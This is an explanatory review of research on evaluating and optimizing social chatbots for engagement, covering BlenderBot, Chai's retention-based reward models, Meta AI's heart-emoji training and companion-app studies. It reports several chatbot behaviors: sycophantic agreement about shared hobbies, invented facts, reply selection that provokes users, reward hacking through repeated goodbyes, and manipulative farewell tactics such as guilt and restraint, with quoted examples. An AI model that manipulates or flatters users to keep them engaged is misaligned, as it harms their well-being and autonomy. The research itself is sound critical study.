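Collecting conversations is slow and expensive, so the team also tried self-chat, in which a chatbot plays both sides and people only do the judging. Six of the seven chatbots ranked in the same order as when they talked to people. Hugging Face's chatbot fell from the middle of the ranking to last place because its conversations with itself quickly degenerated. Self-chat was also more sensitive. Among nine pairs of chatbots that earlier researchers had rated on a scale, it showed a statistically significant difference in engagingness in all nine, compared with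 five for the ratings and three for ACUTE-Eval with human conversations. Self-chat therefore suits quick comparisons during development, as long as someone checks the results with real people.

### Training data and a minimum length

Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, built BlenderBot in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. As with Meena, the training loss was next-word prediction. The team first trained the networks on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then on about 460,000 messages from four collections that crowd workers had written to show particular skills:

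- In ConvAI2, based on PersonaChat, the workers make friendly conversation while playing a persona.
- In Empathetic Dialogues, one worker describes a personal situation and the other listens sympathetically.
- In Wizard of Wikipedia, one worker discusses a topic in depth with the help of Wikipedia.
- Blended Skill Talk combines the three. One of the workers could use replies suggested by chatbots that had each learned one of the skills.

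In its announcement, *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020), Facebook AI argues that a network that imitates average conversations won't necessarily learn what the best conversationalists do. In self-chat, judges preferred the model with the extra training by 60% to 40%, according to the 2021 published version of Roller and colleagues' paper.

Changing how BlenderBot selected its replies made an even larger difference. Facebook's researchers kept beam search, which Google had rejected for Meena, but required each reply to be at least 20 word pieces long. This ruled out "I don't know" as a complete answer. In self-chat, judges preferred the version with this minimum by 83% to 17%. With the minimum in place, judges showed no significant preference between beam search and Meena's sample-and-rank.

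Engagingness influenced the choice of BlenderBot's training data, and the team used it as the score for comparing ways of selecting replies, but it was never part of the training loss.

### Seventy-five percent against Meena

For the final tests, crowd workers held 100 conversations with each version, starting with "Hi!" and lasting at least 14 turns. Google hadn't released Meena but had published about 100 of its conversations, so Facebook's judges compared BlenderBot with those. They also compared BlenderBot with conversations between Google employees. The table gives the share of judgements in BlenderBot's favor:

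| Version | Long conversation, against Meena | Sounds more human, against Meena | Long conversation, against people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 billion, Reddit only | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| 2.7 billion, no minimum length | 50% | 46% | 21% |
| 2.7 billion | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| 2.7 billion, fewer stock phrases | 64% | 70% | 48% |
| 9.4 billion | 67% | 66% | 45% |

The 75% is for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and the 67% is for the much larger one. In a direct comparison, the smaller model won by 56% to 44%, although the larger one had lower perplexity. Lower perplexity had correlated with higher SSA for Meena, but only among versions with the same training data and selection method. BlenderBot's results show how much those two choices matter.

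Facebook AI promoted the 9.4-billion-parameter model as the largest open-domain chatbot ever but quoted the smaller model's 75% result, which readers would naturally assume came from the larger one. It also reported that 67% of judges found BlenderBot more human than Meena, a trivial difference from the paper's 65% for one size and 66% for the other.

Without the minimum length, BlenderBot only tied with Meena. With it, the average reply grew from 9.5 word pieces to 21.3, so BlenderBot usually stopped soon after reaching the minimum. People talking to one another averaged 18. BlenderBot's human partners also wrote more, 16.3 word pieces instead of 11.3, which Roller and colleagues take as a sign of interest. They found that very short replies make a speaker seem bored and very long ones seem rambling. Still, a fixed minimum is a crude rule, since some questions need only a one-word answer.

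The comparison with Meena was not entirely even. Google's employees knew they were talking to Meena, and some greeted it by name, while BlenderBot talked to paid strangers. Google had also removed some toxic conversations before publishing the rest, which may have helped Meena. An outside group, Li, Arnold and colleagues (2021), repeated the comparison for the 2.7-billion-parameter model in *LEGOEval*. Their judges preferred it to Meena by 72% to 28% for a long conversation, and by 68% to 32% for sounding human. With 114 judgements, the margin of error is about 8 points, so this agrees well with Facebook's result. It is good evidence that other judges share the preference, though it doesn't show whether they would still hold it after a longer conversation.

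BlenderBot's near tie with people, 49% to 51%, also depends on whose conversations it was compared with. Against conversations between crowd workers, BlenderBot won 56% to 44%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Roller and colleagues suspect that strangers doing a paid task have duller conversations than coworkers do. They write that they are much further from solving open-domain conversation than these scores would suggest.

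### Stock phrases and shared hobbies

BlenderBot overused certain phrases. In its 100 conversations, the 2.7-billion model wrote "Do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human messages. The team tried to fix this in the training loss itself. For each word, they used

loss = −log P(correct word) − 0.25 × log(1 − P(overused word))

The first term is the usual loss. The second penalizes the network for giving a high probability to a word that would continue an overused phrase. The penalty is about 0.17 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.03 at 0.1.

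The new loss cut occurrences of "Do you have" to 60. It also raised the share of judges who found BlenderBot more human than Meena from 65% to 70%, but lowered the share who would prefer it for a long conversation from 75% to 64%. This looks like another case where the more humanlike chatbot was not the more engaging one, since people in the earlier study had also liked more questions than humans usually ask. But self-chat judges slightly preferred the version with fewer stock phrases, so the evidence is mixed. Roller and colleagues think the test was too short, because a judge who sees "Do you have any hobbies?" once won't be bored by it the way a daily user probably would.

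BlenderBot also tended to agree with people. If someone had a dog, it said that it had one too and loved walking it, and it claimed to like the same bands. Roller and colleagues concede that this can be engaging, but they would want to control it. Their judges were unlikely to penalize it, since a chatbot that claims to share your hobbies seems like good company until you notice that it does this with everyone.

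### What fourteen turns missed

The network's input was limited to the last 128 word pieces of a conversation, so nothing carried over from earlier conversations. Even within a conversation, its replies sometimes didn't reflect what had already been said. For example, it asked what pets someone had after they had mentioned their dog. It also occasionally contradicted itself.

BlenderBot also made up facts. When asked about Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher, it described an Italian football player. The team built another version that looked things up in Wikipedia and got Zaremba right. Judges preferred this version to Meena only 61% of the time, compared with 75% for the version without lookup. Roller and colleagues think that short conversations rarely needed the extra knowledge, and that the chatbot sometimes used it badly or unnecessarily. Judges also weren't told to check facts, so a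 builder who went only by engagingness would have dropped the more truthful version.

Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, argue that tests of this kind hardly cover open-domain conversation. They sorted 50 of Google's published Meena conversations by type, using a list of 39 kinds of everyday talk that includes gossip, making plans and breaking bad news. Both annotators labeled 44 of the 50 as mainly small talk. They also gave that label to 49 of 50 conversations between people, so the instruction to chat about anything caused the small talk, rather than the chatbot.

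They then had one tester hold 16 kinds of conversation, each once with BlenderBot's 2.7-billion-parameter model and once with a person. In one, the tester offered to teach their partner to make lentil soup. BlenderBot accepted eagerly, asked for the tester's favorite recipe, remarked that lentils are versatile, and finally said it didn't want the recipe. The human partner took notes and asked how much tomato paste to use.

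Five judges compared each pair, and they mostly preferred the person in 15 of the 16, but were evenly split on persuasion. This was a small pilot, and the tester knew which partner was the chatbot. Judges also clearly preferred the person for small talk, at which BlenderBot had nearly tied with people in Facebook's test, so the kind of conversation can't explain the whole difference between the two tests. The tester stuck to a purpose even when BlenderBot kept changing the subject, which probably exposed faults that a more easygoing partner would have let pass.

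### Less offensive, equally engaging

A judge choosing a partner for a long conversation might well avoid an offensive chatbot, but only if something offensive comes up. The extra training data had already reduced unsafe replies from 17.8% to 9.5%, as measured by an automatic filter when the 90-million-parameter model replied to Reddit threads.

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried to make BlenderBot safer without making it less engaging. They paid crowd workers to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive and to mark each reply as safe or unsafe. This produced 5,784 conversations, most of which the team used to train a classifier to recognize offensive messages. If the classifier flagged either the user's message or BlenderBot's draft reply, the system changed the subject to a random, harmless topic.

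The team tested the result on 180 other provocative conversations, with three people judging each reply. They also repeated the question about a long conversation, comparing each version with the original 2.7-billion model:

| Version | Acceptable replies when provoked | Judges preferring it to the original | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.0% | – | – |
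| Ordinary safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Classifier trained on provocations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Filter for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Last two combined | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| No classifier; network trained to change the subject | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |

Only the topic filter, which avoided subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, had a statistically significant effect on engagingness, and people liked the chatbot less for it. The filter didn't have this effect when combined with the better classifier. A similar combination also did well, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why. A canned apology was worse than a change of subject, and judges preferred the original to the apology by 60% to 40%.

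The improvement from 55% to 94.4% is large, although the classifier had an advantage because the test resembled its training data. The engagingness result is weaker than it seems, because the classifier changed the subject in about one reply in 300 in ordinary chat, so the judges were comparing two nearly identical chatbots. They didn't rate how it felt to have BlenderBot keep changing the subject, as might happen to someone who wanted to discuss a difficult matter.

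In one example, a user said they went to the park to steal people's things. The original BlenderBot answered that this sounded like a lot of fun and asked about pets, while the safer version suggested talking about Cheetos. A random change of subject is better than approval, but it would be a bad response to someone who mentioned wanting to hurt themselves. Xu and colleagues did not work on replies to such messages.

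### Memory, search and the public

BlenderBot 2, released in 2021, addressed two earlier weaknesses by adding long-term memory and the ability to search the internet during a conversation, according to InfoQ's *Facebook Open-Sources BlenderBot 2.0 Chatbot* (2021). Human judges found that it made 55% better use of previous conversations than the first version. The first BlenderBot couldn't remember previous conversations, so it was easy to improve on, but any chatbot that people might talk to for weeks needs this kind of memory.

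In August 2022 the company, by then called Meta, released BlenderBot 3, which used a language model with 175 billion parameters. Meta opened it to adults in the United States on a public website and asked them to mark bad replies, so that researchers could learn from conversations with the public as well as with paid workers. The companion app Chai later went further in learning from its users' conversations.

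Within days, reporters and other users published conversations in which BlenderBot 3 claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, and criticized Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. These examples show that internet search hadn't made the chatbot reliably truthful, which is unsurprising because the internet contains the same false claims. People tend to share the worst replies, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common such replies were.

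Meta had warned users that the chatbot was likely to say untrue or offensive things, and made them agree not to provoke it deliberately. Joelle Pineau, who led the company's fundamental AI research, said some of the replies were painful to see, but that public demonstrations were important for making such systems robust. Facebook's crowd workers had shown two years earlier how easily people could provoke BlenderBot, and this agreement was unlikely to stop the public from trying.

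## Chai: training on whether the user keeps talking

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, evaluated its chatbots by its users' behavior, whereas Facebook's researchers paid judges to say which chatbot they would rather talk to. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) assume in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer and come back more often. They tested rewards for several kinds of behavior and found that one lengthened conversations the most while a different one brought back the most users.

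### From user behavior to a reward

The chatbot was an ordinary language model, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Chai trained it further to predict the next word of novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. User behavior affected only the selection of replies:

1. The company collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot.
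2. For each reply, it recorded how many more messages the user sent, whether the user pressed a button to get another version, and how many stars the user gave, if any. It turned each of these into a label of 1 (good) or 0 (bad).
3. A small language model, GPT-2, learned to predict one of these labels from the reply and the recent conversation. This was the reward model, and its smallest version was about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size.
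4. When a user wrote a message, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

This is best-of-N sampling with N = 4.

The continuation label for reply number i in a conversation with N replies is

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ N − K, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise

A reply is labeled 1, for engaging, if the user sends at least K more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. Only the last reply in a conversation gets a 0 when K = 1, and the last two do when K = 2. Irvine and colleagues found that K = 2 worked better than K = 1 and that higher values brought no further gain.

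The label is free to collect, but it is a crude measure of a reply's quality. A reply counts as a failure if the user stops chatting because their bus has arrived, and as a success if it makes them angry enough to argue. Users who didn't pay could send only 70 messages a day, and enough of them used all 70 in one conversation to cause a visible spike at that length. The last reply before the limit would get a 0 even if the user wanted to continue, and Irvine and colleagues describe no correction for this.

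### Twelve hours, then thirty days

On its blog, Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric", meaning the share of new users who send at least one message on day 30. Measuring it takes a month and exposes users to a possibly bad chatbot for all that time. The company therefore used mean conversation length (MCL) as a quick substitute:

MCL = (|C₁| + |C₂| + ... + |Cₘ|) / m

Here |C| is the number of messages the user sent in a session, and m is the number of sessions. This metric is nearly the same as XiaoIce's conversation-turns per session (CPS).

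On October 25, 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but about one in a thousand had more than 5,000. A few conversations that long could distort an average, so Irvine and colleagues excluded every conversation of more than 100 messages. This cutoff makes the average steadier, but a change that lengthens a conversation from 90 messages to 110 removes it from the count. The cutoff also leaves out the heaviest use, where harm seems most likely.

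The company first ran a short A/B test of each reward model. It randomly assigned new and existing users to the chatbot with or without the reward model and compared MCL over twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. If a reward model beat the previous best, the company ran a second test, following groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

In the short tests, a reward model trained on 12 million examples of the continuation label lengthened conversations by 50.9%. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a reward model ten times as large added only about 5. Choosing among 16 drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by another 14% but quadrupled the cost of generating replies. One extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%, and the company stayed with four drafts.

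The percentages depend on when the company ran the test. The same reward model, paired with the same chatbot, lengthened conversations by 28% in one test and 37% in another. Because the app and its users kept changing, Irvine and colleagues compare versions only within the same test.

### Longer conversations and return visits

The most informative experiment ran for thirty days and compared three reward models with the plain chatbot. One predicted whether the user would continue, one whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another version, and one whether both would happen. The table shows the change relative to the plain chatbot:

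| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying retention rate. If 1,000 of 10,000 new users had still been using the plain chatbot on day 30, the numbers for the three reward models would have been about 1,121, 1,247 and 1,303.

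Rewarding the chatbot for continuing produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Rewarding it for avoiding retries produced twice that gain in retention with hardly any gain in length. All three versions improved on both measures, so session length had some value as a proxy, but it was a bad way to choose among them. Under the company's procedure, a reward model had to beat the previous best on length before it was given a thirty-day test. If the continuation model had set the record at 23.6%, neither of the other two would have qualified, though both kept more users.

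The paper's abstract reports a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, "which translates to" a gain in retention of more than 30%. But in the experiment that produced the 30% figure, conversations were only 16.8% longer.

A likely explanation is that a question or a provocation can prompt someone to send one more message without making them like the chatbot, whereas a retry is a direct complaint about a particular reply. Yet the retry rate fell by about the same amount in all three versions, so fewer retries can't be the whole reason that more people came back, and something else about the replies must have differed. Irvine and colleagues print no replies from the three versions, so readers can't tell what it was.

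The retention figures also have margins of error of about 4.5 points. If these are standard errors, which the paper leaves unclear, a gap as large as the one between 12.1% and 24.7% would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be due to chance. Still, the result fits the logs of Microsoft's Zo, where the users with the longest sessions came back less often.

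### Four stars out of four

The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. Of these ratings, 84.3% were four stars, 10.8% were three, and 4.7% were one or two. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. Models that predicted ratings of at least two stars and at least three stars lengthened them by 8.7% and 9.8%, respectively.

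When nearly every reply gets the top rating, that rating can't distinguish an excellent reply from an ordinary one. The useful information is in the low ratings, but even if every user had answered when asked, fewer than one reply in a hundred would have had a rating below four stars. Every reply has a continuation label. Still, the company reports only how the star rewards affected conversation length. The retry reward also looked weak by that measure, so a reward for avoiding one-star replies might have done better on retention.

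### An unfinished company paper

Chai released its conversations and models, but only the company can rerun tests on its users. The paper also reads like a draft. It has "X%" in place of a result and "±X" in place of a margin of error, prints one table twice, and includes a note to add a line of discussion. One sentence about the retry tests breaks off. The formula for the continuation label gives one reply both a 1 and a 0, although the explanation next to it makes the intended rule clear. These errors don't affect the three-way comparison, but they suggest that nobody checked the paper carefully.

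More seriously, the company did not measure how its users were doing. People have since linked companion apps to deaths and lawsuits. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) acknowledges that a chatbot could harm users' well-being. Its three pillars are safe content, a stable system, and transparent operation, but a chatbot could satisfy all three while a user became dependent on it.

Chai also used retention to judge its safety measures. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, treat retention after thirty days as a good indication of users' experience. They trained chatbots on corrections that users had suggested to replies and compared them with an older model:

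| Version | Replies rated safe by a classifier | Retention, compared with the older model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe corrections only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| All corrections | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All corrections, plus a filter for unsafe user messages | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that some moderation can increase retention. The filter's result supports this, but leaving unsafe corrections in the training data was also associated with higher retention. Lu and colleagues give no margins of error, and gaps of 7 points could be due to chance if the uncertainty was as large as in the earlier experiment. The classifier looked for toxic language, so it would have let through a sweet message begging a user not to leave.

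### What a reward for replies did to BlenderBot

Chai never reported whether its rewards made replies kinder or more hostile. Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University checked this for a similar method in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2024). They used conversations between the public and BlenderBot 3, with 3.1 million messages from each side, and trained classifiers to predict features of the user's next message, such as its length or mood. For each test message, a smaller BlenderBot model with 3 billion parameters drafted 20 replies, and a classifier picked the one with the highest score.

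Five crowd workers compared each chosen reply with the model's ordinary one. The table's win rate is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 labeled the replies for the other columns, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

| What the classifier predicted | Win rate | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
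| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (ordinary replies) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

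Predicting whether the user replies at all is the same as using Chai's continuation label with K = 1. Pang and colleagues found that selecting for this signal made replies more often controversial and no better according to judges. They suggest that the chatbot may have provoked people into answering. Some engagement signals did improve replies. Selecting for joyful answers and selecting for answers of at least 20 words gave the only two win rates that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Selecting for joyful answers also halved the share of controversial replies.

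Each percentage comes from about 200 replies. The gap between 24.5% and 8.5% controversial replies is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% could be. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send in the rest of the conversation. They dropped the idea because their classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reply evidently has little influence on how long a conversation lasts, or at least too little for such a classifier to detect.

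These results don't contradict Chai's. The crowd workers had instructions to prefer sensible, engaging and friendly replies, while someone on Chai might enjoy a quarrel with a fictional villain. Pang and colleagues also never tested their new versions on real users, so they couldn't measure retention. Rewarding joy also has a drawback. They point out that fewer controversial replies could mean fewer conversations about injustice or a bad day.

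### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how another team at Meta trained the company's assistant, Meta AI, on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. The team chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot will probably both send hearts and come back.

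Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to fine-tune the chatbot. In an A/B test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, or roughly 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. But its score on the helpfulness reward fell by 16%. The share of its replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn.

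The cause was in the training data. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, whereas BlenderBot had asked for information more often when the researchers selected for messages that users answered. Both chatbots learned to produce what usually accompanied the rewarded behavior, whether or not the user wanted to stop. Han and colleagues don't report whether the increase in hearts led any users to return.

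Meta had the same problem with the characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They decided against using it as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because such models' predictions tended to depend on the mood of earlier messages instead of the latest reply. The models could also predict well just by recognizing the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play. The team used the predictions only to help choose good drafts as training examples.

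Nie and colleagues' main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were, and it could fail too. For version 12, a reward model preferred the new replies to the old ones 70.7% of the time on users' messages, yet use per active user fell by 2.9% in a week-long A/B test. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. In other versions, use per active user rose by as much as 19.4%. They also tracked refusals, preachiness and safety violations, but they still defined success as engagement.

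### What Chai did next

Chai's next method mixed several chatbots. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the app picks one of three chatbots at random to write each reply. Each chatbot reads the whole conversation, including what the others wrote, so their styles influence one another. All three still use the reward model to choose among their own drafts. The mixture beat each of the three chatbots alone, as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, on engagement. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is less impressive because GPT-3.5 apparently ran without the reward model. But the three chatbots did use it when tested alone, so mixing seems to have helped.

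The 2024 paper calls engagement, not retention, the main objective. Lu and colleagues argue that retention may not match what is really of interest, and that good conversations keep people captivated for longer. They measure engagement at a given time as

E(t) = (users active around time t) / (all users first assigned to that chatbot)

People who have quit stay in the denominator, so unlike XiaoIce's CPS, this measure can't rise just because casual users leave. But every additional hour in the app still counts as an improvement.

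The company has since added methods that change the chatbot's weights. *CHAI AI the research lab has now trained a social LLM*, a Chai Research press release from June 2025, lists best-of-N sampling alongside direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, and several related techniques. The company credits these with more engaging conversations and better retention on day 30. As evidence of success, it reports that its users spend 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT's users do, or almost three times as long. However, someone who asks ChatGPT a quick question has no reason to stay once it is answered.

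Chai Research's *Applied Research* web page names monetization and engagement as the metrics that rise when the AI gets better. The company's press release *Chai AI Research, 5,000+ GPU Cluster and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) reports annual revenue of about $70 million by March 2026. It also announces a cluster of more than 5,000 processors for further training, which the company says will let it combine better conversation with stricter safeguards, including some for suicide and self-harm.

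## Companion apps: what engagement did to users

Chai's tests measured whether people stayed longer or came back, but not whether they were better off. Chai, Replika and Character.AI are companion apps, which sell social chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) puts the active users of Chai and Replika in the millions, and cites an earlier finding that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their chatbot. An app's objective could harm such users, but so could the character it plays, its memory of what they have told it, or the troubles they had before they downloaded it.

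### What the companies have disclosed

Chai has published by far the most about its objective, while much less is public about Replika's and Character.AI's. Replika advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares" and Character.AI advertises millions of user-created characters, but neither claim shows how the company trains its models, selects replies or decides which version to keep.

Their business models offer a hint. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) point out that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which benefit from longer use. That gives a company a reason to optimize for engagement, but it isn't evidence that the company did so. (Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, is not the Daniel De Freitas who co-founded Character.AI's parent company.)

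### Goodbyes in six apps

De Freitas and colleagues studied goodbyes because they clearly show that the user wants to stop. They first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot, and found that users did so in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot and 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. Most people leave without doing so, but in the longest conversations more than half said goodbye, so an app gets the most chances to respond to a goodbye from its most engaged users.

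The team then tested six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team recorded 200 replies from each app, and two of the authors sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The percentages are shares of all the manipulative replies, and some replies used more than one tactic:

- **Premature exit** (34%) suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
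- **Emotional neglect** (21%) implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot.
- **Pressure to respond** (20%) demands an answer, usually by asking questions.
- **Fear of missing out** (16%) hints at something worth staying for.
- **Restraint** (13%) suggests that the user can't leave without permission, for example by describing the character grabbing their arm.
- **Ignoring the goodbye** (3%) carries on as if the user hadn't said it.

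PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish never did. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The apps' replies were real, but a language model wrote what the abstract calls "real farewells". The most common tactic is also among the mildest, since a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone.

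The study's design leaves four possible explanations for the differences between apps: the characters, the underlying models, the companies' instructions to those models, and the models' training. Users' loneliness can't explain the differences, because GPT-4o played the user on every app. Months of shared history can't either, because the team used a new account or a fresh conversation each time.

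The way characters were written probably explains part of it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team picked popular characters at random, and a jealous vampire may object to a goodbye because its creator wrote it that way. But Replika offers a single supportive companion, and nearly a third of its replies still qualified.

Chai had openly rewarded replies that kept users talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics, which weakens the case that the objective caused them. Its reward model may have learned that pleading drives people away, or the team's automated access to Chai may have bypassed the reward model. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from optimization, developers' instructions or some side effect of training. Flourish is a public benefit corporation with no paid extras, so its rate of zero is consistent with the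 idea that commercial incentives matter, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to prove that they do.

### One more thing before you go

To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to send a farewell and randomly assigned the reply. The neutral reply wished them a calm and peaceful day. The other replies came from the audit. The one for emotional neglect, for example, was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

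In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a farewell and one of these replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply there was a plainer one. The table gives the averages from both experiments:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
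| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The paper's claim that manipulation raises engagement "by up to 14×" comes from this message. That multiple sounds more dramatic than the absolute increase, which was from about a quarter of a message to three and a half.

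The team's analysis attributes the extra messages to anger for all five tactics, and also to curiosity for fear of missing out, rather than to enjoyment. Among 250 people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot as they left. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and it worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. This is good evidence that a chatbot can get users to send more messages without giving them anything in return.

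However, the neutral reply closed the conversation, while the others gave people something to answer. The team didn't test a friendly question, which might have kept people just as long. The participants were also paid strangers who said goodbye when told to, and someone who needs to sleep might respond differently.

The risk to the company depended on how obvious the tactic was. Restraint and emotional neglect made people more inclined to quit, warn others and think that the company deserved a lawsuit. Fear of missing out, which gained the most messages, had no significant effect on any of these. A company that tested farewells by session length would therefore keep that tactic, and would probably get few complaints. But participants were reacting to a two-line exchange with an imaginary app. Users who hear "one more thing" every night may get tired of it, and a month-long retention test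 like Chai's would be a better check.

### Loneliness: what researchers randomized

Some people do benefit, at least briefly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using an ordinary assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seemed to explain the relief. De Freitas, who criticized the farewells, also led this work, which included a week-long study of daily 15-minute conversations. In a six-week study, college students who were given a wellness companion reported better well-being than those who weren't.

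In another experiment, however, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer. The comparison wasn't quite even, because participants had first met their peers briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show the effects of using a companion for years.

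OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

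Participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The table gives their estimates after adjusting for starting levels and daily use. Minus signs are better for the user. The last row is a slope, so its size isn't comparable with the others:

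| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (not randomized) | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The effects of voice and topic were tiny on scales that run from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. Voice users did slightly better than text users, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent. These results don't fit the simple idea that a more humanlike or intimate chatbot makes people dependent.

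The voices increased engagement. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. The first two rows of the table compare people with equal daily use, so they would hide any harm the extra minutes with the voices may have caused.

Participants who used ChatGPT heavily had worse results on every measure, including less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so those whose month was going badly may have turned to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't rule this out. The trial is also only indirect evidence about companion apps, since about 70% of the participants had never used one. Those who had were more dependent on ChatGPT by the end, which could reflect either their habits or the kind of person who seeks out a companion.

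### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI themselves, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, and spending less time with people in person statistically accounted for most of that association.

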